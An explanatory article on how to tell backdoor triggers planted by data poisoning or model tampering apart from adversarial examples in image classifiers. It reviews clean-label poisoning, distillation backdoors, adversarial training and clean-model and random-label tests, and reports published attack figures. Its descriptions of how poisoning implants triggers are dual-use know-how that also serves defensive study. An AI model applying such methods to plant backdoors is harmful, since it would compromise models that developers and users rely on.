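# Telling backdoor-triggered inputs from adversarial examples: the tests and their limits

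## What separates a backdoor from an adversarial example

Adversarial examples and backdoors can both make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker has put into a model by tampering with its data, training, weights or architecture. A backdoored model works normally until its input carries the trigger, the pattern or transformation that activates the backdoor. The two attacks can look identical to someone who sees only inputs and outputs, because in either case an attacker may add a small mark to a picture and the model returns the wrong label.

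The difference still matters for fixing the problem. If the model has a backdoor, somebody had access to its data, code or weights, and a new model trained from trusted materials should not have the fault. If the mark is an adversarial perturbation, nobody tampered with the model, and a new one may well have the same weakness.

### The corner patch

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, describes such a classifier as a function with many adjustable parameters. The function turns an image into a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the correct labels on a set of example images as closely as possible. Developers then measure accuracy on images kept out of training.

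Suppose a classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes and answers "bird" whenever a black-and-white pattern, three pixels by three, appears in the corner of a photograph. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses this pattern and label to illustrate the standard backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. In that paper the pattern is a trigger, but a pattern with the same effect could have a different origin. The field's main terms correspond to the possible origins.

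Suppose first that the model is clean and an attacker has one photograph of a dog. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with very little alteration. People still see a dog in the altered photograph. The attacker usually sets a limit on how much any pixel may change, then searches within that limit for the version of the photograph to which the model assigns the highest probability of "bird". The result is specific to that photograph, so the attacker needs a new search for the next one.

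A universal perturbation removes this restriction because it is one fixed alteration that causes errors on most of the inputs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such alterations exist for large image classifiers. They tested six networks and let no pixel change by more than 10, on a scale where the brightest value in an average image is about 250. A single perturbation per network changed the labels of between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of 50,000 images not used to compute it. The perturbations also transferred between networks, and the one computed for the VGG-19 network changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. In 2025, NIST still cited that transfer as a sign that different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

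These perturbations cover the whole image faintly. An adversarial patch covers a small part of it and is not meant to be invisible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations at once, so that it would produce one chosen label wherever it lay. In their demonstration, an untampered classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. A patch that has to work on every image, in every position and for a chosen label must be much larger than an alteration made for one image, where a single pixel can sometimes be enough. A patch that makes a clean model output "bird" is therefore quite possible, but these results give little reason to expect that an arbitrary pattern of nine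 pixels out of 1,024 would do so.

Data poisoning means inserting or altering examples in the training set. Its older form lowers a model's accuracy across the board, which makes it easy to notice, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020). Backdoor poisoning preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker stamps the corner pattern on a few training photographs and labels them "bird", and the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of birds. When Turner and colleagues reproduced this attack in 2019, 75 stamped photographs in a training set of 50,000 were enough. An attacker who supplies the training code or the finished model can also plant a backdoor without touching the data.

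### The formal conditions

Write *k*(*x*) for the label that a classifier gives to an image *x*, and *v* for an alteration added to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call *v* universal if it meets two conditions, where P is the probability over images drawn at random from the natural ones:

‖*v*‖ ≤ *ξ*

P[ *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the alteration, and *ξ* is the largest value allowed. The second line requires the label to change, to any other label, on all but a small fraction *δ* of images. In the 2016 experiments, most images were given one of a few "dominant labels" that nobody had selected.

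For a backdoor, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give a different pair. Here *y* is the correct label, *y*ₜ the target label (the answer the attacker wants), and *x* ⊕ *η* an image with the trigger applied:

P[ *k*(*x*) = *y* ] ≥ 1 − *ε*

P[ *k*(*x* ⊕ *η*) = *y*ₜ ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

The first line keeps accuracy high on clean inputs, so a routine check does not reveal the backdoor. The second requires the target label on nearly all triggered inputs. In practice, researchers report the attack success rate, which Turner and colleagues define as the share of test images from outside the target class that receive the target label once they carry the trigger. The measure excludes the target class because, with ten equally common classes, a patch that did nothing would otherwise score about 10 per cent on an accurate classifier.

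The two pairs of inequalities do not separate backdoors from adversarial examples, although only the adversarial pair limits the size of the change and only the backdoor pair requires a particular label. An accurate classifier that nobody has tampered with satisfies both backdoor inequalities if a sticker makes it label nearly every image a toaster, because neither inequality contains a term for how the model was made. Wang and Zhao therefore add a third condition, that a clean model should rarely give the target label to triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues had already included a comparison with an honestly trained model in their 2017 definition.

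### By effect and by cause

Whether a triggered input counts as an adversarial example depends on whether we classify it by its effect or its cause. If we go by effect, only the input and the model's answer matter. An image of a dog with a patch in the corner that the model labels "bird" is then an adversarial example, because it is an altered input that the model misclassifies. If we go by cause, we have to look at the model's history, because the patch belongs to a backdoor only if tampering created the model's response to it.

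Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, argue most strongly for defining backdoors by their effect. They call backdoors "weaker versions" of universal perturbations because both produce the attacker's label on any input, but the backdoor attacker must also change the model. They add that the backdoor literature mostly fails to acknowledge this connection. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, similarly define a trigger as any transformation that moves an input only a small distance and yields the target label with high probability. They describe backdoors as attacks on training, but their definition of a trigger doesn't mention training, so a strong targeted perturbation on a clean model would meet it.

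Many triggered inputs, though not all, are adversarial examples by effect, and how many depends on what counts as a small alteration. One of the triggers that Abad and colleagues discuss blends a faint picture *τ* into the whole image, giving (1 − *α*)*x* + *ατ*. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no pixel changes by more than *α*, so the blend passes the same kind of test as a universal perturbation. The corner patch fails that test because its nine pixels may change from black to white, but it easily passes a test that counts the pixels changed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built what they call semantic backdoors, which respond to a feature already present in ordinary inputs, such as a certain name in a film review. Nobody alters the review, so it is not an adversarial example by effect.

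Defining a backdoor by its cause is the older and still the more common approach. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that one can think of adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack introduces a backdoor. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker must control. Adversarial examples require control of test inputs, while backdoor poisoning requires control of both training data and test inputs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a backdoor attack as one that implants hidden behaviour in a model. But usage is still not settled. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) searched for image transformations that would make an untouched classifier of handwritten digits tell letters apart. They describe the result as activating a backdoor instead of installing one, although the classifier had no backdoor under the definition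 by cause.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare backdoors and adversarial examples in a table that shows how much the two have in common. In the table, "trojaning" means changing the model directly. In a "blind" backdoor attack, which they introduced, the attacker alters part of the training code but never sees the data or the finished model.

| | Adversarial, one input | Adversarial, universal | Backdoor by poisoning | Backdoor by trojaning | Blind backdoor |
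|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | queries, or none if any wrong label will do | queries | change the data | change the model | change the code |
| Attack modifies the model | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Access to inputs at time of use | required | required | required | required | optional |
| Pattern both universal and small | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Complex behaviour | limited | no | no | no | yes |
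| Known defences in 2020 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only the row on modifying the model separates the two families by definition. The other rows record what attackers had managed by 2020, and two of their entries need qualification. The "no" for small universal perturbations makes sense only if "small" refers to area, because the perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are very faint but change every pixel. The "no" under known defences comes from the paper that introduced the attack, which also proposes a defence.

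Gao and colleagues draw a similar distinction based on cause. They call a universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because it acts like a backdoor but is an intrinsic property of a clean model. They name two differences. An attacker can choose any backdoor trigger, whereas a universal patch depends on the model. Triggers also usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. The first difference is more useful, because if someone could choose a pattern first and then make the model respond to it, the response very probably came from tampering. A high success rate is weaker evidence, since it is a matter of degree and a large enough adversarial patch can also achieve one.

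Tampering can also have effects that the attacker never trained for. Abad and colleagues ran an ordinary adversarial search for the target label on backdoored models. The search found other alterations that worked about as well as the original trigger, and many of these pushed the model's internal activations in the same direction as the trigger did. After defences had cut the original trigger's success rate to chance, such alternatives still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that backdoored models disproportionately often assign adversarially perturbed clean images to the target class. Such alterations are produced by an adversarial method, but their success may depend on the tampering.

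### Adversarial perturbations in the training data

In dirty-label poisoning, the kind described above, the attacker gives the stamped photographs a false label, so anyone who inspects the data will find dogs and cars marked "bird". In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned photograph keeps its correct label, so an attacker using the corner patch stamps only photographs of real birds.

The naive version of this attack hardly works. Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that with a quarter of the target class stamped, the attack success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten possible target classes. The model could already recognise the birds by their appearance, so training did little to make it rely on the patch in the corner. The researchers made the birds harder to recognise by applying adversarial perturbations, computed on a separate model, to the training photographs before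 adding the patch. They kept the changes slight enough that people would still see birds. With 75 such photographs, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for half of the classes.

The attacker uses the adversarial perturbations only during training, to steer what the model learns. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker puts the plain patch on an ordinary photograph of a dog, and the model classifies it as a bird. Turner and colleagues also tracked the model's error on the poisoned photographs during training. The error was low with the patch in place but stayed high throughout without it, so the model was relying on the patch to classify them. The use of adversarial perturbations to build an attack is therefore no evidence that the finished trigger works as an adversarial perturbation.

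### Three hypotheses

For any given trigger, the reading by cause leaves three possibilities open.

The model's response to the trigger may come entirely from the poisoned data or the altered weights. In that case, the corner patch had no effect on the model's output before the tampering. This is the textbook picture of a backdoor, and the clean-label experiment fits it, but that experiment shows only that the tampered model relies on the patch, not how a clean model would have responded to it.

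The response may instead have existed before the tampering, in which case the patch would have produced "bird" just as often on a clean model. Adversarial patches show that this is possible. Wang and Zhao suspect that some published backdoor attacks come close to it. These attacks target knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and try to pass a backdoor from one to the other. Several of them optimise the trigger until it strongly resembles a universal perturbation. Wang and Zhao conclude that many such triggers work more as adversarial perturbations than as genuine backdoor triggers.

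Tampering may also strengthen a weakness the model already had. For example, a patch might make the model label 30 per cent of photographs "bird" before the attack and 98 per cent after it. The backdoor is real, since most of the effect came from tampering, but the clean model already responded to the patch. Wang and Zhao list several attacks whose designers deliberately chose universal perturbations as triggers. In those cases, the natural first guess is that the effect comes partly from tampering and partly from an existing weakness.

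An attack success rate of 98 per cent on the tampered model is compatible with all three hypotheses. Different hypotheses may also hold for different photographs with the same trigger. For example, the patch might make the model classify a frog as a "bird" even without the poisoned data, but make it classify a truck as a "bird" only after training on that data.

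## Giving the same triggered input to different models

The most direct way to choose between these hypotheses is to apply the trigger to a clean model too and compare the attack success rates. The clean model should have the same architecture and task as the suspect model, so that tampering is the only important difference between them. If the corner patch succeeds 98 per cent of the time on the suspect model, a clean rate of 1 per cent means tampering created nearly all of the response, while a clean rate of 97 per cent means it added almost nothing. A clean rate well between the two suggests that tampering created only part of the response.

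A clean model will sometimes choose the target label anyway, because some images belong to that class and it makes mistakes on others. Wang and Zhao allow for this in the exact form of their 2025 condition. Let *p*₀ be the share of ordinary images to which a clean model *k* gives the target label. They call a trigger "weak" if

P[ *k*(*x* ⊕ *η*) = *y*ₜ ] ≤ *p*₀ + *ε*ₜ

and they typically set *ε*ₜ at 0.1. For an accurate classifier of ten equally common classes, this allows the target label on at most about 20 per cent of triggered images. They call the rise above *p*₀ the trigger's gain. A trigger whose gain on a clean model exceeds 10 percentage points fails the condition, and they regard it as at least partly an adversarial perturbation.

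### Triggers that already work on clean models

Wang and Zhao applied the condition to ADBA and SCAR, two of the attacks designed to pass a backdoor from a tampered teacher model to its student.

Wang and Zhao applied the ADBA trigger to CIFAR-10 images and gave them to a clean ResNet-34, a common image network, which assigned the target label to 94.41 per cent of them. The tampered teacher did so for 97.64 per cent, so the tampering added about three points. The gain from adding the trigger was smaller on the tampered teacher, at 71.30 points against 85.06 on the clean model. The tampered teacher's accuracy had dropped from 90.63 to 73.75 per cent, and it was probably already giving the target label to many ordinary images, which left less for the trigger to add.

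ImageNet-50, a set of larger photographs in 50 classes, gave a very different result. The clean model chose the target label for only 1.18 per cent of triggered images, while the tampered teacher chose it for 90.09 per cent. That difference alone is not clear evidence of a backdoor, because the teacher's accuracy had fallen from 74.09 to 27.34 per cent and the trigger's gain on it was only 17.63 points. These figures suggest that the teacher gave the target label to most images with or without the trigger. The success rate on a tampered model therefore needs to be compared with both the clean model's answers to triggered images and the tampered model's own answers to ordinary ones.

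SCAR's trigger is meant to stay inactive in the teacher and work only in the student. The full attack takes more than 20 hours on a fast graphics card, so Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version, which finds a trigger that works on clean models and then trains the teacher to ignore it. On a clean teacher, the trigger's gain was 14.41 points when no pixel could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At limits of 16, 24 and 32, the gain rose to 69.68, 87.95 and 89.80 points. On the tampered teacher, the trigger's success rate never exceeded 1.54 per cent.

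The usual pattern is reversed here, since the clean model responds to the trigger and the tampered one does not. At the largest limit, the trigger worked on 84 to 88 per cent of images in students distilled from the tampered teacher. When Wang and Zhao substituted a weak trigger, the students' success rate was only about 2 per cent. They conclude that the attack suppresses the teacher's response to a strong universal perturbation, and that the student does not inherit this suppression. On this account, the student responds much as a clean student would.

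These measurements have limits. No public code for ADBA existed, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version, and they tested SCAR only in simplified form. They were also proposing a rival attack, BackWeak. Still, another experiment supports their reading of ADBA. They weakened its trigger in steps until the gain on a clean teacher fell from 85.06 points to zero, and the success rate on the tampered teacher fell with it, from 97.64 to 8.09 per cent. If the attack had depended mainly on the tampering, it should have kept working after the trigger lost its adversarial effect.

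Some triggers work on a tampered model even though they have little effect on a clean one. A plain white five-by-five-pixel square had a gain of 0.59 points on the clean teacher and a success rate of 98.50 per cent after Wang and Zhao had tampered with the model. The BackWeak trigger succeeded on 4.89 per cent of images before the tampering and 99.97 per cent after it. The square is better evidence that tampering created the response, because nobody had optimised it. The search for the BackWeak trigger favoured patterns that raise the target label's probability on a clean model, as long as they changed few labels. Such a trigger can still exploit an existing weakness, because the limit applies only to label changes and not to smaller shifts in probability.

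### A trigger that works before poisoning and better after it

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the clearest measurements of a mixed case in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*. They sort triggers by their effect on a clean classifier. A positive trigger moves the input towards the target label, a negative trigger moves it away, and a neutral trigger makes no difference. They consider most earlier backdoor triggers neutral. Their attack uses positive triggers, which are targeted adversarial perturbations computed separately for each image on a clean network. The attacker adds some of these perturbed images to the training data with the target label, and later perturbs new images in the same way.

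The attack might succeed only because the perturbations are adversarial, in which case the poisoning would be unnecessary. In an appendix, the researchers checked this by comparing a clean PreResNet18 classifier with one of the same architecture whose training data included 1 per cent poisoned images. They computed the perturbations on four kinds of network, allowed no pixel to change by more than 8/255, and recorded how often each classifier gave the target label. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show these success rates in per cent, and the last two are calculated from them.

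| Network used to compute the trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model | Increase | Smallest possible share that worked on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89 | 81.57 | 40.68 | 22.46 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80 | 84.06 | 40.26 | 27.86 |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52 | 96.52 | 21.00 | 72.04 |
| ResNet18 | 61.36 | 96.82 | 35.46 | 58.18 |

The poisoned model's success rate is higher than the clean model's in every row, by at least 21 points and by 34.35 points on average. The clean model's rates run from 41 to 76 per cent, whereas they would be close to zero if poisoning had created the whole response. On average, the clean model's success rate was 62 per cent of the poisoned model's. The perturbations exploited a weakness of the clean model, and poisoning made that weakness considerably worse.

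A difference in percentage points can understate the effect of poisoning when the trigger already works well on a clean model. PreResNet18 has the smallest increase in the table, but poisoning supplied 21 of the 24.48 points that remained to be gained. With EfficientNet-B0, it supplied 40.68 of a possible 59.11, which is a smaller proportion.

The last column concerns individual inputs. In the first row, the two success rates add up to 122.46 per cent. If both classifiers received the same perturbed images, at least 22.46 per cent of the images must have succeeded on both, since the total exceeds 100 per cent by that amount, and at least 40.68 per cent must have succeeded only on the poisoned model. Different hypotheses can therefore hold for different inputs in the same set, and we cannot tell which holds for a given input from the poisoned model's answers alone.

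In a second experiment on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of trigger using one randomly chosen target label. Positive triggers succeeded 74.82 per cent of the time on a clean classifier and 99.91 per cent on a poisoned one. For a BadNets-style patch, the figures were 0.52 and 99.87 per cent. The success rates on the poisoned models were almost equal, so someone with only those models could not have told that the positive triggers mostly worked without poisoning, whereas the patch depended on it. The results of both 2024 experiments are single figures with no measure of variation between training runs, but random variation is unlikely to account for differences this large.

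### Adversarial training as a second comparison

Another comparison uses a model that someone has trained to resist adversarial examples. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the model's error *ℓ* on each image *x* with label *y*. Adversarial training first looks for the altered version *x*′ on which the model does worst, and then reduces the error on that:

min over *θ* of Σ max ℓ( *f*(*x*′; *θ*), *y* ), where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

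In adversarial training, the training radius *ε* is the most that any one pixel may change. If triggered inputs were ordinary adversarial examples, this training should stop them. If the trigger still worked, we might infer that it worked in some other way. Two groups of researchers tried this on poisoned data and got opposite results.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made backdoors more effective. They put small stickers on training images from the target class, left the correct labels in place, and trained one network normally and another adversarially. With adversarial training, the attack success rate rose from 17.2 to 67.2 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 64.1 to 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9 to 65.4 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.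 A different method, which trains networks to be provably resistant to small perturbations, raised the rate on MNIST from 36.3 to 92.4 per cent.

The rise also persisted when the attack was changed. The success rate of a single-pixel trigger rose from 12.2 to 57 per cent on MNIST and from 31.1 to 69.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. With 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned instead of 5, the sticker's success rate rose from 15.2 to 88.9 per cent. Placing the sticker in a random corner of each image made little difference to the adversarially trained networks.

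A year later, Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, reported that adversarial training gave almost complete protection. They put a faint "X" in the top left corner of MNIST digits, gave those digits a false label, and repeated the experiment for each of the ten target labels. After ordinary training, the attack succeeded essentially every time, whether 5 or 30 per cent of the training data carried the X. After adversarial training, it succeeded between 0 and 6 per cent of the time. The table compares their results on MNIST with those of Weng and colleagues at the same level of poisoning.

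| | Weng and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned data | 5% | 5% |
| Training radius, with pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trigger | sticker, 3 × 3 pixels | "X" that changes no pixel by more than 0.3 |
| Labels on poisoned images | correct | false |
| Success after ordinary training | 17.2% | 100% |
| Success after adversarial training | 67.2% | 0–1% |

The strength of the trigger and the labels on the poisoned images are more promising explanations for the conflicting results than the size of the network or the length of training. Manoj and Blum used a small network and only two passes through the data, which may have mattered, but two passes were enough for ordinary training to implant the backdoor perfectly. The data set cannot explain the conflict because both groups used MNIST, and the training radius alone cannot explain it either.

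Suppose the attacker adds the X to a copy of a handwritten 4 and labels the copy 0. The X changes no pixel by more than 0.3, so the copy lies within the training radius of the plain 4. Adversarial training on the plain 4 therefore penalises the model unless it also labels the copy as a 4, while the poisoned example penalises it unless it labels the copy as a 0. The model cannot satisfy both, and most of the training examples are clean. With 5, 15, 20 and 30 per cent of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained model got 7, 17, 22 and 33 per cent of the training labels wrong, which suggests that it learned nearly all the true labels and hardly any of the false ones.

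Weng and colleagues used triggers that can exceed the radius used in adversarial training. One trigger removes the blue from part of a CIFAR-10 image, which can change a blue value by as much as 255, when the training radius is 8. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how a model responds to such a large change. This would explain why the training failed to stop the triggers, but not why they became more effective.

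The correct labels may account for the increase. As with the stamped birds in clean-label poisoning, a network that can recognise a 7 by its shape can classify it without relying much on the sticker. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on the many faint cues that small perturbations can destroy, but a bold sticker survives such perturbations. Weng and colleagues give this explanation and support it with pictures of what the networks respond to, in which the adversarially trained network relies more on features that people would recognise. They note that the missing blue is an exception, because it is hardly a robust feature to the human eye, yet its success rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent. In the experiments with the X, the success rate could not rise because the attack already succeeded every time after ordinary training.

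Manoj and Blum also prove a result that depends on the trigger being one the learner has prepared for. They define a robust loss, the share of training examples that some permitted alteration would make the model misclassify. Their theorem assumes that the learner knows the set of permitted alterations, that the trigger belongs to it, and that the learner can minimise the robust loss. It also assumes that the associated family of loss functions has a finite VC dimension *d*, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Then a number of examples on the order of

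( *d* + log(1/*δ*) ) / *ε*²

is enough, with probability 1 − *δ*, either to learn a model that resists the backdoor or to reject the training set as corrupted. Here *ε* is the error that the learner will tolerate, not the training radius.

The second outcome, rejecting the data, is harder to achieve in practice than the theorem may suggest. In Manoj and Blum's experiment with 0 as the target label, the robust loss after adversarial training was 0.09 on clean data, 0.13 with 5 per cent of the data poisoned and 0.41 with 30 per cent poisoned. The rise to 0.41 would be easy to notice, but 0.13 is only 0.04 above the clean value, and they put the sampling error of such an estimate at up to about 0.02. The learner would also have to know what the clean value should be. Manoj and Blum leave open how far adversarial training can detect backdoors in deep learning generally.

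### Later replications

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the increase and found where it stops. They put a small checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and adversarially trained networks with different radii. The attack success rate rose with the radius and reached 100 per cent at 12/255. At 16/255 it dropped almost to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 70 per cent. They call Weng and colleagues' earlier findings "incomplete" because they did not account for the radius. But a trigger's size relative to the radius is only part of the explanation, because a black-and-white checkerboard changes many pixels by far more than 16/255 and so was still outside the radius when the attack success rate dropped.

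The kind of perturbation used in training mattered at least as much. Gao, Wu and colleagues also tried spatial adversarial training, which shifts pixels to new positions instead of changing their values. It cut the success rate of the checkerboard patch from 100 to 3.03 per cent. They suggest that the shifts distort the patch, so the model learns not to depend on it. Spatial training did not work well against a trigger that blends a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image, but ordinary adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 cut that trigger's success rate from 98.47 to 4.56 per cent. Even a blend at 2 per cent opacity can exceed that radius, so this trigger very probably lay outside it too.

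Random disturbances were less effective. Random shifts that lowered accuracy about as much as spatial adversarial training left the patch with a 44.98 per cent success rate. Combining the two kinds of adversarial training lowered the average attack success rate over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent.

These 2022 results resolve much of the contradiction, because the same backdoor may become stronger or disappear depending on the radius and kind of perturbation. The earlier view persists, however. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical analysis of attacks and defences, summarises the experimental literature as showing that models robust to some adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks."

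Adversarial training is a poor test of whether a trigger is an adversarial example, though it can be a useful defence. The faint X shows this most clearly. In Manoj and Blum's figures, it had a success rate of zero on every model given ordinary training on unpoisoned data. It is therefore a backdoor trigger by the clean-model test, but adversarial training stopped it.

Adversarial training also does not reliably stop ordinary adversarial examples. In Weng and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 48.9 per cent of adversarial images correctly, and the ImageNet network only 18.4 per cent. A trigger that still works on such a network may therefore be adversarial.

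### Where the clean-model test fails

The clean-model test checks the cause more directly, but it needs a model that is known to be clean. Someone who has downloaded a finished classifier may have neither the data nor the money to train another. If they do have the data, the attacker may have tampered with it. A second model trained on the same stamped photographs would learn the same response to the corner patch, and the two success rates would match even though the backdoor was real. They would also match for a natural backdoor, a trigger-like pattern that works on normally trained models although nobody planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every existing defence rests on assumptions, stated or not. The main assumption here is that the comparison model is clean.

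*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) offers a partial remedy for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The method compares the delivered model with separately trained ones, using their behaviour around a set of reference inputs to measure the distance between them. When the researchers simulated an attacker who trains the backdoored model to resemble a clean one, the distance shrank, but for both kinds of backdoor they tried, it remained larger than the distance between two clean models. Knowing the reference inputs in advance helped the attacker very little, though the researchers suspect that this is because academic data sets are so well curated. The method does not require the trigger, so a large distance is evidence that someone tampered with the model but does not show whether the tampering caused its answer to a particular input.

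Architecture can also distort the comparison. In the 2024 appendix of Huang and colleagues, the clean PreResNet18 gave the target label to 75.52 per cent of images with perturbations from its own architecture, but only to 40.89 per cent with perturbations from EfficientNet-B0. An investigator who compared a suspect model with a clean one of another design might therefore blame tampering for a low clean rate when the perturbation had merely failed to transfer. *SoK* (2023), a systematic study of triggers in image classification, found that larger models are more vulnerable to backdoors, that training from scratch makes the attack easier, and that the success of a planted trigger can depend on where it lies in the image. The clean model should thus match the suspect one in size and training method, and the investigator should apply the trigger in the same position to both.

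Testing a single suspicious image on a second model may be misleading, even if the two models are perfectly matched. In the experiment with a single target label, Huang and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations on one clean PreResNet18 and tried them on another that differed only in its random starting values. About a quarter of them failed to produce the target label on the second model, so two models can disagree even when neither has a backdoor. A fixed trigger that works on thousands of images in one model and on almost none in the other is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a disagreement on one image.

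The remaining difficulty is the threshold. Wang and Zhao made three versions of their trigger for ImageNet-50, each with a looser limit on its adversarial effect than the last. On the clean teacher the gains were 6.72, 10.81 and 21.26 points, so only the first version meets their 10-point threshold. After tampering, all three succeeded at least 99.98 per cent of the time. The threshold puts the first two versions in different categories, even though tampering raised their success rates by 93 and 89 points and so accounts for most of the response to both. It also puts the second version in the same category as the ADBA trigger on CIFAR-10, whose success rate rose by three points after tampering.

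## Training with randomly chosen labels

Someone who can train models can choose the target label at random. If a trigger works only because classifiers already associate it with one particular class, it will usually fail when a different class is drawn. If training on triggered images creates the association, the trigger should work for whichever label is drawn. This procedure has no standard name, but it can be described as a "random-label test".

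To run the test with the corner patch, the researcher first decides on the patch, including its position and brightness. A random number generator then picks one of the ten classes, for example "ship". The researcher stamps the patch on a small share of the training images from the other nine classes, labels them all "ship", and trains a new model on them together with the ordinary data. Finally, the researcher stamps the patch on photographs the model has never seen, leaving out real ships, and counts how many the model labels "ship".

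### The odds of a lucky match

If the model learned nothing from the stamped images and the patch simply pushed photographs towards "bird", the test would succeed only when the generator happened to pick "bird", a one in ten chance. With three independent draws, each with a newly trained model, the chance of picking "bird" every time would be one in a thousand.

The evidence is stronger still if the chosen labels differ. If the generator picks "ship", "frog" and "ship" and the patch succeeds every time, a fixed push towards one class cannot explain the results. The push might instead vary between training runs, so that one network treats the patch as a sign of birds and the next as a sign of trucks. Each run would then have a one-in-ten chance of matching the chosen label, and the chance of three matches would again be one in a thousand.

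A trigger might also push some photographs towards one class and some towards another. Write *a*ₜ for the attack success rate that a fixed trigger would have on a given clean model if the target label were *t*. The model gives each photograph only one label, so with *n* equally common classes

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *n* / (*n* − 1)

For ten classes, the rates add up to at most 111 per cent, which can exceed 100 because each rate leaves out a different class. At most one label can therefore have a rate above 56 per cent, and the average rate for a randomly drawn label is at most 11 per cent. If a trigger succeeds 95 per cent of the time for a randomly drawn label, the model has probably learned to associate the trigger with that label. Several such results make this very likely.

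### Experiments with drawn and assigned labels

In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran a test close to this one, comparing several kinds of trigger with one randomly drawn label and 1 per cent of the data poisoned. With a single draw, there is a one-in-ten chance of picking the label that a trigger already pushes images towards. Their results rule this out for the BadNets-style patch, because it almost never made a clean classifier predict the drawn label.

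A researcher can also rule out luck by trying every label. Manoj and Blum did this in 2021 with their faint X trigger. After ordinary training, their ten success rates add up to about 1,000 per cent, whereas a fixed trigger on a clean model could reach a total of only about 111 per cent. Turner and colleagues also tried the same corner pattern with different target labels when they reproduced the standard attack in 2019.

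In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) tied random triggers to every label in a single model. They filled each trigger with new random pixel values. They also assigned each label its own region of the image and trained the model to output the label whose region contained the trigger. The attack success rate was about 100 per cent for every label on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images was 92 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for a clean model.

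An existing weakness is a very unlikely explanation for this result. Random pixels would have had to push a clean model towards a different class in each region, and each time towards the class the researchers had assigned. The researchers did not assign the classes at random, so the one-in-ten odds do not strictly apply, but their method did not search for triggers that suited a particular label. Salem and colleagues consider this a limitation of the attack, though it makes the result better evidence that the model learned the triggers in training.

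Their most advanced attack succeeded about as often but is weaker evidence. For this attack, the researchers train a second neural network jointly with the classifier to generate a trigger for a given target label. Training adjusts the triggers to whatever the classifier responds to, so some of the attack's success could come from weaknesses the classifier would have had anyway.

### When the trigger depends on the label

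The one-in-ten argument holds only if the trigger does not depend on the label. Someone who draws the label "ship" and then computes a perturbation towards it has run an ordinary targeted adversarial attack, which would work just as well for any other label. The limit of 111 per cent does not apply in this case either, because each label has its own trigger and each success rate can approach 100 per cent on a clean model.

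In their main attack, Huang and colleagues first draw a wrong label uniformly at random for each image they poison, then compute the perturbation that moves the image towards that label. Although the labels were random, clean classifiers often gave the intended label. Huang and colleagues average their success rates over the target labels, so their highest clean rate corresponds to a total of about 755 per cent for ten labels, nearly seven times the limit for a fixed trigger.

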